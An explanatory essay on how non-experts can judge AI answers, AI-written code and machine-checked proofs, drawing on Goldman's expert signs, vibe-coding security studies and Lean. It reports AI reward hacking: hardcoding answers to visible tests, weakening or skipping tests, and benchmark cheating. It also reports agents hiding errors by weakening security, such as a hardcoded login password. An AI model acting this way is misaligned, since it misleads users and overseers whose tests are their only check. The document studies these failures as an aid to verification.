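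### Judging the expert instead of the answer

A person who can't judge an argument may still be able to judge the person making it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree.

He calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they have one. The same statement can change from one to the other. His example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer could say whether this is right, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone repeatedly gets predictions like this right, a novice can conclude that they know something, without learning how they do it. Similarly, a person who doesn't know what is wrong with their air conditioner can tell whether it is cooling the room after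 the engineer leaves.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the experts' arguments, including how they deal with each other's objections
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. Arguments are harder for a novice to use, because much of what experts say to each other is esoteric. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect good coaching.

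Agreement among experts counts for less if they aren't independent. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who gives a claim even odds of being true should raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, after this expert endorses it. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, the probability stays at 80%, however many such followers are added. Goldman shows that the same is true of someone who only sometimes follows the first expert, if they are as likely to do so when the claim is false as when it is true.

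### Does it take expertise to recognise an expert?

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right things to look for, but argues that using them well takes expertise that novices lack. A well-prepared industry spokesperson can outperform a real climate scientist in a debate. People who reject climate science often admit that most experts disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. Scientists have to rely heavily on each other, and only someone who knows the field can judge how much is too much. Track records are also harder to interpret than they look. If your new brake pads work, you know that your mechanic can fit them, but not whether you needed them.

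In Levy's view, people mostly use these signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the experts universities employ. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will come to trust the wrong experts in the same way, so telling them to check credentials won't help.

Levy's argument is convincing for long-running public disputes, especially where one side has the money to imitate expertise, but less so for everyday cases. He says that disputes tend not to last when a track record is easy to read, because people use it to settle them. If so, the remaining disputes are a biased sample, made up of the cases where novices' methods failed. He also concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out, since a novice can build on whatever the rival experts agree about.

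### Applying the same signs to an AI

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, looks at how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Some of Goldman's signs apply to chatbots better than others.

**Track record** partly carries over to AI. A user can count how often an AI's repair instructions fixed the problem or its predictions came true. Levy notes that he can easily see when ChatGPT has broken down, even though he doesn't understand how it works, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But that reveals only the crudest failures, not a well-written wrong answer. The record also covers only questions whose answers the user could eventually check, and if Wei's "verifier's law" holds, AI will tend to do worse on the rest.

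**Agreement** among AI systems is easy to get and can be very weak evidence that an answer is right, particularly if they have seen each other's answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied debates among groups of AI models. When most of a group started with the same wrong answer, the debate ended with every model agreeing on it 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama models. Without communication, the models still all agreed on it 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

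In *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), too, wrong majorities often led models that had been right to give up the correct answer. The debaters struggled most with questions they couldn't easily reason about, much as Laughlin and Ellis would have expected. Debate can also remove a useful warning. A novice who sees two AIs disagree knows that at least one of them is wrong, but *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate erases the disagreement that verification needs. Even when some disagreement survives, it isn't safe to side with the majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which mostly used older models, groups of three ended up divided on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (26%).

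AI systems also defer to human experts. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that models moved towards answers labelled as coming from human experts, even when those answers were wrong. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that this effect grew with the endorser's claimed expertise, that models became more confident in the resulting errors, and that reasoning models were about as susceptible as others. If someone tells an AI that their lawyer thinks the deposit is safe and asks whether that's right, a "yes" may mostly repeat the lawyer's opinion. They would learn more by asking each AI separately, without mentioning the lawyer.

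**Performance in argument** transfers least well to AI. Goldman distrusted smoothness in coached witnesses, and chatbots are usually smooth whether or not they are right. He thought it a better sign when one expert could answer objections that the other couldn't, but a single AI answer has no real opponent. The user can ask the AI to argue against itself, but then the same system writes both sides and may miss the same objection twice. Novices can judge an argument more reliably when it includes a step they can test themselves. If an AI argues persuasively that the ball costs 10 cents, they can still subtract that from the bat's $1.00 and find a difference of 90 cents instead of the required $1.00.

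## What does running the code tell a person who cannot read it?

When an AI writes a program, a user who knows no programming can run it and look at the result instead of judging an argument. But one run shows only that the program starts and gives this output for this input. It does not show what happens with other inputs, whether a stranger could misuse the program, or whether anyone will be able to fix it next year. If the program analyses something, the run also does not show whether the program's method suits the question.

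### Three orders and a refund

Suppose a shop owner who can't program asks an AI for a calculator that takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. The owner tries orders of $60, $100 and $250, and the calculator gives $60, $90 and $225. All three are right, and they rule out some likely mistakes, such as a wrong percentage or a discount that starts just above $100.

Then a customer buys an $80 coat and a $40 scarf for $108 and returns the scarf. The program treats the return as an order of minus $40, which is below the $100 discount threshold, so it refunds the full $40, although the customer paid only $36 for the scarf after the discount. The customer ends up paying $68 for the $80 coat.

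The owner can expose this fault by testing an order that reaches $100 only with both items, then returning one of them. Thinking of this test takes no programming knowledge, but the owner has to remember that customers return things and notice that the price of each item depended on the whole order. Anyone who has worked at a till might think of it, but someone building the same calculator for a trade they don't know probably wouldn't.

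The owner also has to decide the right refund, which is $36 if the customer keeps the discount on the coat and $28 if an order that falls below $100 loses its discount. The *specification*, the statement of what the program should achieve, included only 10% off orders of $100 or more, so it doesn't determine which refund is right.

A check's *coverage* is the share of possible errors that it can reveal. Running three ordinary orders gives poor coverage, and running thirty more would hardly improve it. The shop's old records are a better source of tests because they contain cases the owner wouldn't think of. Suppose 3% of past transactions were returns of this kind, and staff worked out the refunds correctly by hand. If the owner runs 20 past transactions picked at random, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none is such a return. With 100 transactions, the chance falls to 5%.

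### When the code runs but the method is wrong

A person can't use old receipts to check an AI's explanation of why sales jump on certain dates, because nobody has a record of the right answer. The AI can write code to analyse the sales data, and the code can run without errors while leaving out the cause.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether people notice such mistakes. The researchers recruited 10 people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Llama-3.1-70B analysed 27 weeks of figures for an imaginary TV company, writing code for eight tasks and revising it until it ran without errors. The participants read a plain-language account of the method and results but never saw the code. The researchers had corrected the account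 wherever it misdescribed the code.

Every analysis had at least one flaw, and the researchers took several steps to get participants to look for flaws. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers got a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

Even so, participants didn't catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Although they worked in marketing, most didn't notice that the analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays. Participants were better at spotting a mistaken step than a missing one. For example, nobody named any of the variables the AI should have added to help predict sales. Some objections were also wrong, as when one person wanted to test a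 model on more data than the AI had used to build it.

A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. One task was to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tried only $1,000. Only 5 of the 10 participants noticed that this didn't answer the question, though noticing it requires no technical knowledge.

Virk and Liu then ran a second survey, with 18 new people and fresh AI analyses. When the text laid out the AI's method as separate steps, 8 of 9 people caught the pricing flaw. When each step also came with two technical alternatives, only 4 of 9 did. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical, but on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were so small that, if the alternatives made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as 8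 versus 4 about one time in eight.

The model is also old, and a current one would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. People would then encounter flaws less often, but there is no obvious reason they would be better at noticing them. The code for all eight analyses ran without errors, so running it successfully didn't help participants find what was wrong.

### Building software without reading it

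In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an AI, trying out the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts of it, lists "run-and-see validation" among their habits and describes this as "equating success with correctness".

Running code can reveal bugs to a person who cannot read it. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary school teacher with no software background who wrote a specification in Romanian, had the AI build the app, tested it and got its bugs corrected. She is one of the paper's authors, and a single success doesn't show how often others fail.

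In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students built small web apps by prompting an AI, without ever seeing the code. The researchers chose apps with buttons and screens partly because users can easily judge how these behave, which is also why Wei thinks a layperson can check a website. Students who knew more computer science still built better apps, even after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. The correlation was .39, which explains only about 15% of the variation in scores. Better writers also built better apps (.29). Knowing computer science may have helped students describe what they wanted or think of what to try.

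Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, beginners and professionals. All three groups thought AI-written code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and knew that it could look right while hiding deeper problems. But about 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, while non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never do. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

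People reported these habits themselves. The differences between the groups were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had used vibe coding, and how much they coded without it. People who coded more without it checked more often, so practice may matter more than job title.

Giving up on debugging makes a program especially hard to maintain. A program that works today may need repair when a tax rate or an online service changes, and a successful first run doesn't show whether the owner will be able to repair it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study by Chou and colleagues in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI.

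*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found too little evidence to determine which tasks vibe coding works better for.

### Code that works and code that is secure

Testing the program on random old receipts will probably expose a fault that turns up in 3% of sales. It protects much less well against an attacker, who searches for the one input that breaks the program.

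To measure how often working code is also secure, researchers can start with a feature that a human programmer wrote with a security hole and later repaired. They delete the feature from the project and ask a coding agent, an AI that edits files and runs commands by itself, to write it again. Then they run one set of tests to see whether the new version works and another to see whether it has the same security hole.

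*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 186 features. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of them, but the code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the 186.

Endor Labs, a software security company, has since run newer models on these tasks, leaving out a few whose security tests it considers unfair. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the results for September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks and secure working code for 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 84.9% and 11.2% on Endor Labs' leaderboard. The share of tasks with secure working code more than tripled in six months, but someone who only tried the features would have noticed almost no change.

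*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1% of them. The gap between how often code works and how often it is also secure can be narrower. On 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code 94.2% of the time and secure working code 86.7%.

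| Source of the scores | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Haynes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Haynes | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% | about 28% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |

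The figures in the last column depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Zhao's and Wu's teams deliberately picked places where programmers had already made a security mistake, so their figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary code. But the security tests check for known holes, and code that passes them may have others.

In one of Wu's examples, running the code would give a user little sign of a security flaw. The model Kimi-K3 wrote a component that imports data from uploaded files. It also wrote 33 checks, and the code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests. But the code failed all four security tests, because the file reader the model chose carries out instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Two other models used a safe version of the same reader, and both versions work with an ordinary file.

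A novice can improve the odds of getting secure code a little by asking for it. When Wu's team added a one-sentence request for secure code to each task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. Two other models improved by more than 15 points, and a fourth hardly improved. Security holes that came from an unstated rule, such as which data to keep private, mostly remained. An app's owner may know such rules without knowing any code, so it seems worth writing them into the specification, though Wu's team didn't test this.

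At least one of the six agents wrote secure, working code for 44% of the tasks, but a user who asked all six would have to know which one.

### Failures in apps that people use

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 live web apps whose code was at least 90% AI-written. AI tools searched for flaws, and two of the researchers confirmed that attackers could exploit them. The researchers found at least one such flaw in 182 of the apps (91%) and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 flaws as high or critical in severity. The study doesn't show how many of the builders were novices, or how secure comparable human-written apps are.

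Some of the failures were serious. A healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information. Deng and colleagues also cite an official 2025 record of a weakness that let people read users' data on sites built with Lovable, a popular app builder, without logging in.

In another app, the login page looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password. The code included a comment about adding the check later. Whoever built the app presumably typed in their own email and password and got in, as expected. Anyone could have found the fault by typing a wrong password, but people who test a login tend to check only that it lets them in.

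No such simple test would have caught a fault in an app that was supposed to encrypt its secrets. The code called an encryption function that doesn't exist. This caused an error, but other code handled it and the app carried on without effective encryption.

Trying to fix a visible problem can also create a hidden one. In 100 of the 1,186 cases, the AI had removed an error by weakening a protection. In one app, it dealt with a login error by adding a second way in, with a fixed password written into the code. This removed the error message, which was the only sign of trouble that a novice could see.

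Deng and colleagues then recreated 70 of the situations where an AI had introduced a flaw, to see what would prevent the flaw. With a short, non-expert prompt, it came back in 25.7% of runs. Telling the AI that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, while asking it to review its changes barely helped (23.8%). A professional-sounding prompt full of technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the AI followed the instructions too literally. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the AI had recognised the risk and often left a warning or comment instead of fixing it. So a novice should at least read the AI's warnings and ask it to deal with them.

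### Passing the tests without doing the task

If the shop owner gives the AI the three test orders in advance, the program could consist of just three rules: for $60 answer $60, for $100 answer $90, and for $250 answer $225. It would pass every test without being able to calculate a discount.

AI developers call this reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several forms, including writing code to fit the visible tests and changing the tests, for example by weakening or skipping them.

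*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models cheat to pass tests on programming problems. As *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, one expected answer in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct program fails and a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

*SpecBench* (2026) appears to find the opposite. It measures the gap between how many visible tests and how many hidden tests an agent's software passes, and the gap was larger for weaker models. Both results can be true, because SpecBench's tasks can be solved honestly and stronger models are probably better at doing so, whereas on ImpossibleBench skill can only help a model cheat.

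*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports more recent figures from Endor Labs' September tests. On about 200 tasks, the company confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 38 by Opus 5 and 40 by Fable 5. But in 16 of Fable 5.1's 17 cases, the model remembered the project's real repair from training. This does the user no harm in itself, since a remembered repair may work well, but it inflates the score and makes it a weaker guide to how the model would do on a program nobody has written before. When Endor Labs discounted the cheating, Opus 5's share of working code fell from 92.2% to 73.7%.

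Fixed answers and weakened tests harm users most when the tests are their only check. A programmer who opened the discount calculator would see the three rules immediately, but the shop owner sees only three correct results. If the AI also wrote the tests, the owner may not know what the tests check.

The owner can protect against fixed answers by keeping some tests out of the conversation, because the AI can fit its code to any example it has seen. For instance, an order of $137 should come to $123.30, and a program with only three stored answers can't produce that. SpecBench's hidden tests work the same way. If the program fails and the owner reports the figures to the AI, the next version needs a new test.

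### When running the program is enough

Suppose someone asks an AI for a script to rename 300 holiday photos by date. They run it on a copy of the folder, check that there are still 300 photos, look through the names and delete the script. Running it is enough for this job because they have checked the whole result and the script won't be used on other files. Strangers can't access it, it won't need maintenance, and any mistake would affect only the copy.

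Seeing the result is enough only if the person can tell a right result from a wrong one. If a script prints the average value of last year's orders, a wrong average looks much like a right one. The person could run the script on five orders and compare the result with an average worked out by hand. That would catch an arithmetic error, but perhaps not an error caused by counting refunds as sales.

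Running the code is also enough to check many programs that people keep, such as a classroom quiz or a hobby project, as long as faults show up in use and do little damage. Much of what novices build is probably like this. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 65% of non-developers used vibe coding for hobby or creative purposes, and 17% for production work in their jobs.

Running the code is no longer enough when a program handles other people's data or money, or when strangers can reach it. Deng and colleagues advise treating AI-built apps as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. An expert can review the code, but that costs far more than having an AI write it. Haynes assumes half an hour per change at $100 an hour, which comes to about $7,800 for the 156 working changes that Fable 5.1 produced, against $672 for the AI's whole run. All 156 need review because only 67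 are secure, and the functional tests don't show which.

The shop owner can reasonably use the discount calculator at the till after trying it on old receipts and a few returns, because a mistake costs a few dollars and staff may notice it. If the owner later asks the AI to turn it into an online shop that stores customers' addresses, the same tests would still pass, but someone who understands security would need to check the code.

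## What does a checked proof tell a person who cannot follow it?

The shop owner can test only a limited number of orders, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. But a proof is useful only to someone who has reason to think it is valid. Readers need to know some mathematics to judge a proof that an AI writes in ordinary prose. If the AI writes it in a formal language instead, a program called a *proof checker* can test every step.

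### Judging a proof in prose

Here is an argument that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*. Let *n* = 3*k*, where *k* is a whole number. Then *n*² = 9*k*², which is 3 × 3*k*², so 3 divides *n*².

Every line is correct, but the argument assumes that 3 divides *n*, which it should prove. It shows that if 3 divides *n*, then 3 divides *n*², which is the reverse of the claim. A valid proof could start with a number *n* that 3 doesn't divide, which must be 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2. Its square is then 9*k*² + 6*k* + 1 or 9*k*² + 12*k* + 4, and both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. So if 3 doesn't divide *n*, it doesn't divide *n*² either.

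In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for this theorem. The undergraduates were studying mathematics or training to teach it, but they did no better than chance at telling which arguments were proofs. They tended to focus on surface features, and were perhaps even worse at judging proofs than they or their teachers realised. Eight people is a tiny sample, but Weber (2008) concludes from several studies that mathematics teachers have the same difficulty. A novice is unlikely to do better, and AI-written arguments usually look more polished than students' arguments.

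People who know more than a novice also miss mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI. Three of them, none of which came with a formal proof, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians' most popular proof checker is Lean, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Here is a two-line theorem in Lean's language, about the deposit in the supply contract:

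```
theorem deposit (Trust Separate Safe : Prop) (h1 : Trust → Separate)
    (h2 : Separate → Safe) (t : Trust) : Safe := h2 (h1 t)
```

The three capitalised words stand for the claims that the supplier holds the deposit in trust, that the deposit is separate from the supplier's other assets, and that the deposit is safe in a bankruptcy. The theorem assumes that the first claim implies the second (*h1*), that the second implies the third (*h2*), and that the first is true (*t*). The proof is the expression at the end, `h2 (h1 t)`.

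Lean hands this expression to its *kernel*, a small program that *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as having "the minimum amount of machinery required" to build and check statements in Lean's logic. The kernel works from the inside out:

1. *h1* needs a proof of Trust, and *t* is one, so `h1 t` is a proof of Separate.
2. *h2* needs a proof of Separate, and `h1 t` is one, so `h2 (h1 t)` is a proof of Safe.
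3. The theorem promised a proof of Safe, so the kernel accepts it.

If the AI had skipped a step and written `h2 t`, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because *h2* needs a proof of Separate and *t* is only a proof of Trust.

The kernel would return the same result if someone replaced these words with unrelated ones. The theorem shows that the deposit is safe *if* both rules hold and the supplier holds the deposit in trust. The client still needs a lawyer to say whether those conditions are met.

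Long proofs are made of steps just as small, and they can cite theorems already in a library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales. Because the kernel tests the finished steps, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a chatbot found them. Writing those steps used to be the hard part. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long.

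The kernel could have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof they had asked for. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unasked. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

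### What the verdict leaves to people

Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and Comparator tests whether the AI proved that statement or a different one. This leaves a novice in different positions on different questions:

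| Question | What answers it | Does it take mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | Running one or more checkers | No |
| Did the author add assumptions? | Listing the axioms | No |
| Is this the theorem in the trusted file? | Running Comparator | No |
| Does the trusted file say what people meant? | Reading the statement and its definitions | Usually |
| Does the prose explanation match the formal proof? | Reading both | Yes |
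| Is the result new? | Searching the literature | Yes |

The question about assumptions matters because anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a novice can compare this list with the three standard ones in the Lean Language Reference: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The novice doesn't need to know what these mean.

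The statement is harder to check. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A formal version would say that for every such number *n* there are numbers *p* and *q* that add up to *n*, where *p* is prime ∧ (and) *q* is prime. If the AI wrote ∨ (or) instead, only one of the two numbers would have to be prime. This is easy to prove, because *p* can always be 2, which is prime. For 28, the numbers would be 2 and 26. Every checker would accept the proof, the list of axioms would look normal, and someone who couldn't read the statement might think they had a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

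Other mistakes make a statement too strong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives the example of a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempted proof, and that failure might lead people to the mistake. The ∨ in the Goldbach example makes the statement easier to prove, so it gives no such warning.

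Sometimes the formal proof covers a lesser result than the paper does. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved more, but a novice who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

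Authors can also overstate their own results by accident. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that a small website checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

Even an expert may struggle to read a statement if its definitions are long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. The post considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense, since a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the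 list and make the theorem false, but it doesn't replace reading the definitions.

A checked proof also doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with both a prose proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two proofs don't correspond. An AI can change the argument to get a proof through Lean, so the theorem in the Lean file can be sound while the prose contains a gap.

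Translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, provably harder than deciding whether a program will stop, so no method works for every text. People can still compare a particular statement with its translation, and they do this for important theorems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published the proof on 20 November 2026. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, reports that the proof came with a four-page brief but no traditional written version, because the AI's draft ran to 250,000 pages. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody has to read them to know that the theorem is true.

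The theorem's statement is one line of code. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) and gives another. In words, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

A novice can read this sentence but can't tell whether it states the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

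Even so, the first version of the formal statement had a flaw that a novice wouldn't have known to look for. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that it lacked the words "nor 1", an omission pointed out by two mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has a meaningless one there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis was true. Since it isn't 0, the omission made no difference.

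A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

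Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the last part. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof as a 7.7 GB download, with the commands to run. On a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 GB of memory, con-leche checks it in under four minutes. However, older versions of two checkers "declined" the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. A novice might mistake this for a rejection.

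Sutherland ran these checks using Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. The verdict came from fixed programs, and it would be much weaker evidence if it were Claude's opinion. Other people ran the programs too, including the mathematician Michael Rubinstein. He also tested a rewritten proof of only about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all six kernels accepted it.

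Explaining the proof to people has gone more slowly. Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI systems, was 265 pages on 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't meet this standard. This is a reasonable complaint from mathematicians, who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. It matters less to a novice, who couldn't have followed a good prose proof either and only wants to know whether the result holds.

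In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, raises an objection more relevant to novices. He believes results verified in Lean but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right that novices rely on the people who wrote the checkers and those who read the theorem's statement, but they rely on them for much less than they would with a prose proof. The same checkers are used for every theorem, so many people have reason to look for faults in them, and many experts can read a one-line statement.

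### Amateurs with open problems

More than 600 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős were still open in August 2026. Hi-News.ru's *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026) reports that a 23-year-old with no mathematical training gave one of Erdős's problems to ChatGPT, which solved it in 80 minutes. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, confirmed the result. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*, which seems to describe the same case, reports that Jared Duker Lichtman at Stanford, who had spent seven years on Erdős problem 1196, received an amateur's answer to it by email.

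The AI supplied the idea, but the amateur needed mathematicians to establish that it worked. That doesn't scale well, because few people have the knowledge to judge such an answer, and their time is limited.

With a proof checker, the amateur could find out alone whether the proof holds. Chaudhuri (2026) reports in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent writing Lean proofs solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems by itself, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and running Lean on it solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

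Most attempts still fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems, selected partly for their difficulty, and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also repeat Tao's warning that announced successes are misleading, because people don't announce their failures and mathematically sophisticated users may have steered the AI.

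A low success rate matters much less to a novice, though, when a checker catches the failures. Someone who tried all 68 problems in Lean would get two accepted proofs and know that the other 66 attempts had failed. If they had asked for prose proofs instead, they might have had 68 convincing documents and no way to tell which were correct.

A person who cannot follow a checked proof would still need help understanding what it means. Star Fleet Math, an AI system built by Colin Snyder, lists Lean-based solutions to 27 Erdős problems. One of them, problem 123, concerns three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, no two of which share a factor above 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different products of their powers, with no product in the sum dividing another. With 2, 3 and 5, for example, 19 is 9 + 10, or 3² + 2 × 5.

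The question as posted allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be 1. If all three are 1, the only product is 1, so no larger number can be made and the answer is "no". Snyder's system proved that the answer is "yes" when all three are greater than 1, and its Lean code labels this the "intended" statement. Erdős probably did mean this, since the posted version is trivial, but that is a judgement, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of either version.

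The kernel also can't show whether the result is new. According to the site, many problems listed as open already have informal or partial answers online, and its builders tried hard to avoid these. An amateur who doesn't know the field could check a proof correctly and then learn from a specialist that someone had published the answer decades ago.

### Proofs about software

A program can come with a formal proof too. Suppose the AI proves that the shop's discount calculator takes exactly 10% off every order of $100 or more. The proof covers every such order, so a program with three stored answers could never pass. But the calculator would still refund the full $40 for the returned scarf, because the proved property doesn't cover returns.

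The owner could ask for proof of a second property, that no customer ever pays less than 90% of the list price of what they keep. For the $80 coat that means at least $72, and the customer pays at least that much whether the shop refunds $36 or $28 for the scarf. The faulty calculator leaves the customer paying $68, so no one can prove that it has this property, and trying to would probably reveal the fault. The owner can think of the property without knowing how to program, but someone who can read the formal language has to confirm that the AI translated it correctly.

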